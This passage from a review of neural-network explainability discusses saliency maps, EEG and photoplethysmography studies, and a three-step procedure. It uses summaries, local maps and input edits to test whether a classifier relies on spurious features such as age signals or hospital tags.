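The mix of photographs makes the overall accuracy harder to interpret. The network reported an animal in 10 of the 14, so someone who always answered "yes" would have been right 71% of the time, more often than the average participant with maps. Participants didn't know this, and the photographs had middling scores, which made them harder than usual. The study also covered only two classes and one network. These limits keep it from giving a general estimate of how well people can predict a classifier's answers, but it is still good evidence that noticing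 highlighted features isn't enough to predict them.

Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend combining saliency maps with a global measure of how much a feature affects a class, such as how much a nose matters for "cat". A map shows that the nose mattered in one photograph, but not how much the score for another photograph would change without the nose.

### Local and global explanations of medical signals

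Two studies of medical signals combine local and global explanations by averaging. In *EEGDecoder-x*, Suffian, Mammone and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify people as having Alzheimer's disease, having Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease or being healthy controls, using EEG (electrical recordings of brain activity). They recorded 12 people in each group with 19 electrodes. They tested the network on each person in turn after training it on the others, and it classified 35 of the 36 correctly.

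The local explanations show which electrodes and moments mattered in a five-second recording, so they can direct a neurologist to a particular part of it. One method combines gradients with the network's attention weights, which give some electrodes more influence than others. The other, occlusion, hides part of the signal by replacing it with the signal's average. Averaging the local explanations over all recordings and over time gives a global map for each group, showing which regions of the scalp mattered most.

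The two methods agreed moderately well on which electrodes mattered, with a median rank correlation of about 0.59 for both diseases and 0.31 for the controls. Suffian and colleagues argue that this agreement reduces the risk of a Clever Hans effect. But both methods can identify an electrode as important without showing whether the network is detecting disease in its signal or something else.

The network could have partly used signs of age in the recordings, since the median age was 79 in the Alzheimer's group and 61 in the other two. If it did, both methods could correctly highlight the electrodes that carried those signs, and the maps would look consistent even though the feature was spurious. Neither the local nor the global explanations showed whether this had happened.

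The second study concerns photoplethysmography, which uses light to measure the pulse. In *Explainability Metrics of Deep Convolutional Networks for Photoplethysmography Quality Assessment*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to recognise 30-second recordings spoiled by artefacts, such as those from movement. One network received the signal as a list of numbers and the other as an image. Both were about 99% accurate.

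An expert had marked the artefacts in 825 test recordings. For each recording, Zhang and colleagues computed the share of the attribution that fell inside the marked sections, which they call congruence:

congruence = Σ_j z_j·a_j / Σ_j a_j

Here a_j is the absolute attribution at point j, and z_j is 1 if the expert marked that point and 0 otherwise. The local maps show which parts of one recording influenced the network. The average congruence over all the recordings can be used to compare whole networks. Averaged over three attribution methods, it was 50.8% for the first network and 36.0% for the second.

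To interpret these percentages, we need to know what share of a recording the expert had marked, because congruence would equal that share if the attributions were spread evenly over the recording. The difference between the networks also depends on the attribution method, since it was 28 percentage points with Guided Backpropagation but only 5 with Integrated Gradients.

Congruence seems to measure something different from accuracy. Across 25 further networks trained on different amounts of data, the correlation between the two was 0.48, which wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Some networks with over 90% accuracy had attributions scattered over the recording or concentrated on its clean parts. These networks are worth examining further, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attributions may also be wrong. They could have checked this by replacing a marked artefact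 with a clean pulse and seeing whether the prediction changed.

### From a suspicion to a test

The evidence supports a procedure with three steps:

1. **Use a summary to find a candidate.** For images, group the saliency maps and inspect examples from each group. For data in tables, permutation importance can identify inputs that seem too influential. A drop in performance at another hospital can show that there is something to look for.
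2. **Use local maps to see where the candidate appears.** Inspect images that contain it, and explain the score of the class it seems to favour. Explaining the scores of other classes can help too, because the network may be using the feature's absence, as the skin-lesion classifier did with missing patches.
3. **Change the input to confirm it.** Remove the feature from images that have it, add it to images that don't, and measure how the predictions change. Make a similar edit elsewhere in the image as a control.

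The small classifier shows how the steps work together. Suppose x1 is a real sign of disease and x3 is a hospital tag that always matches it. The table compares the original network, which uses x1, with the equally accurate one that uses x3 instead.

| Check | Original network | Network that uses the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real inputs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy after shuffling x3 | 100% | 50% |
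| Gradient for x3 when x1 = x2 = x3 = 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient for x3 when x1 = x3 = 1 and x2 = -1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does flipping x3 alone change the prediction? | Never | Always |

Shuffling identifies x3 as a candidate. The gradient highlights x3 for the first input but not for the second, so a person who saw only the second map would miss the problem. Flipping x3 reveals the problem for both inputs. In tabular data, shuffling already changes the input, so it overlaps with flipping. In a photograph, a tag covers many pixels and its position may vary, so someone usually has to identify it before editing it.

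A successful edit confirms that the network uses one feature, but it may use other spurious features as well. A failed edit is harder to interpret if the network can get the same information from elsewhere in the image. For instance, removing one of two tags might not change the prediction.

Some features can't be edited. For example, nobody knows exactly how to make an EEG recording look 18 years younger without changing signs of disease. Researchers can instead change which people they test. Testing the EEG network on healthy people in their late seventies would show whether it mistakes old age for Alzheimer's disease.
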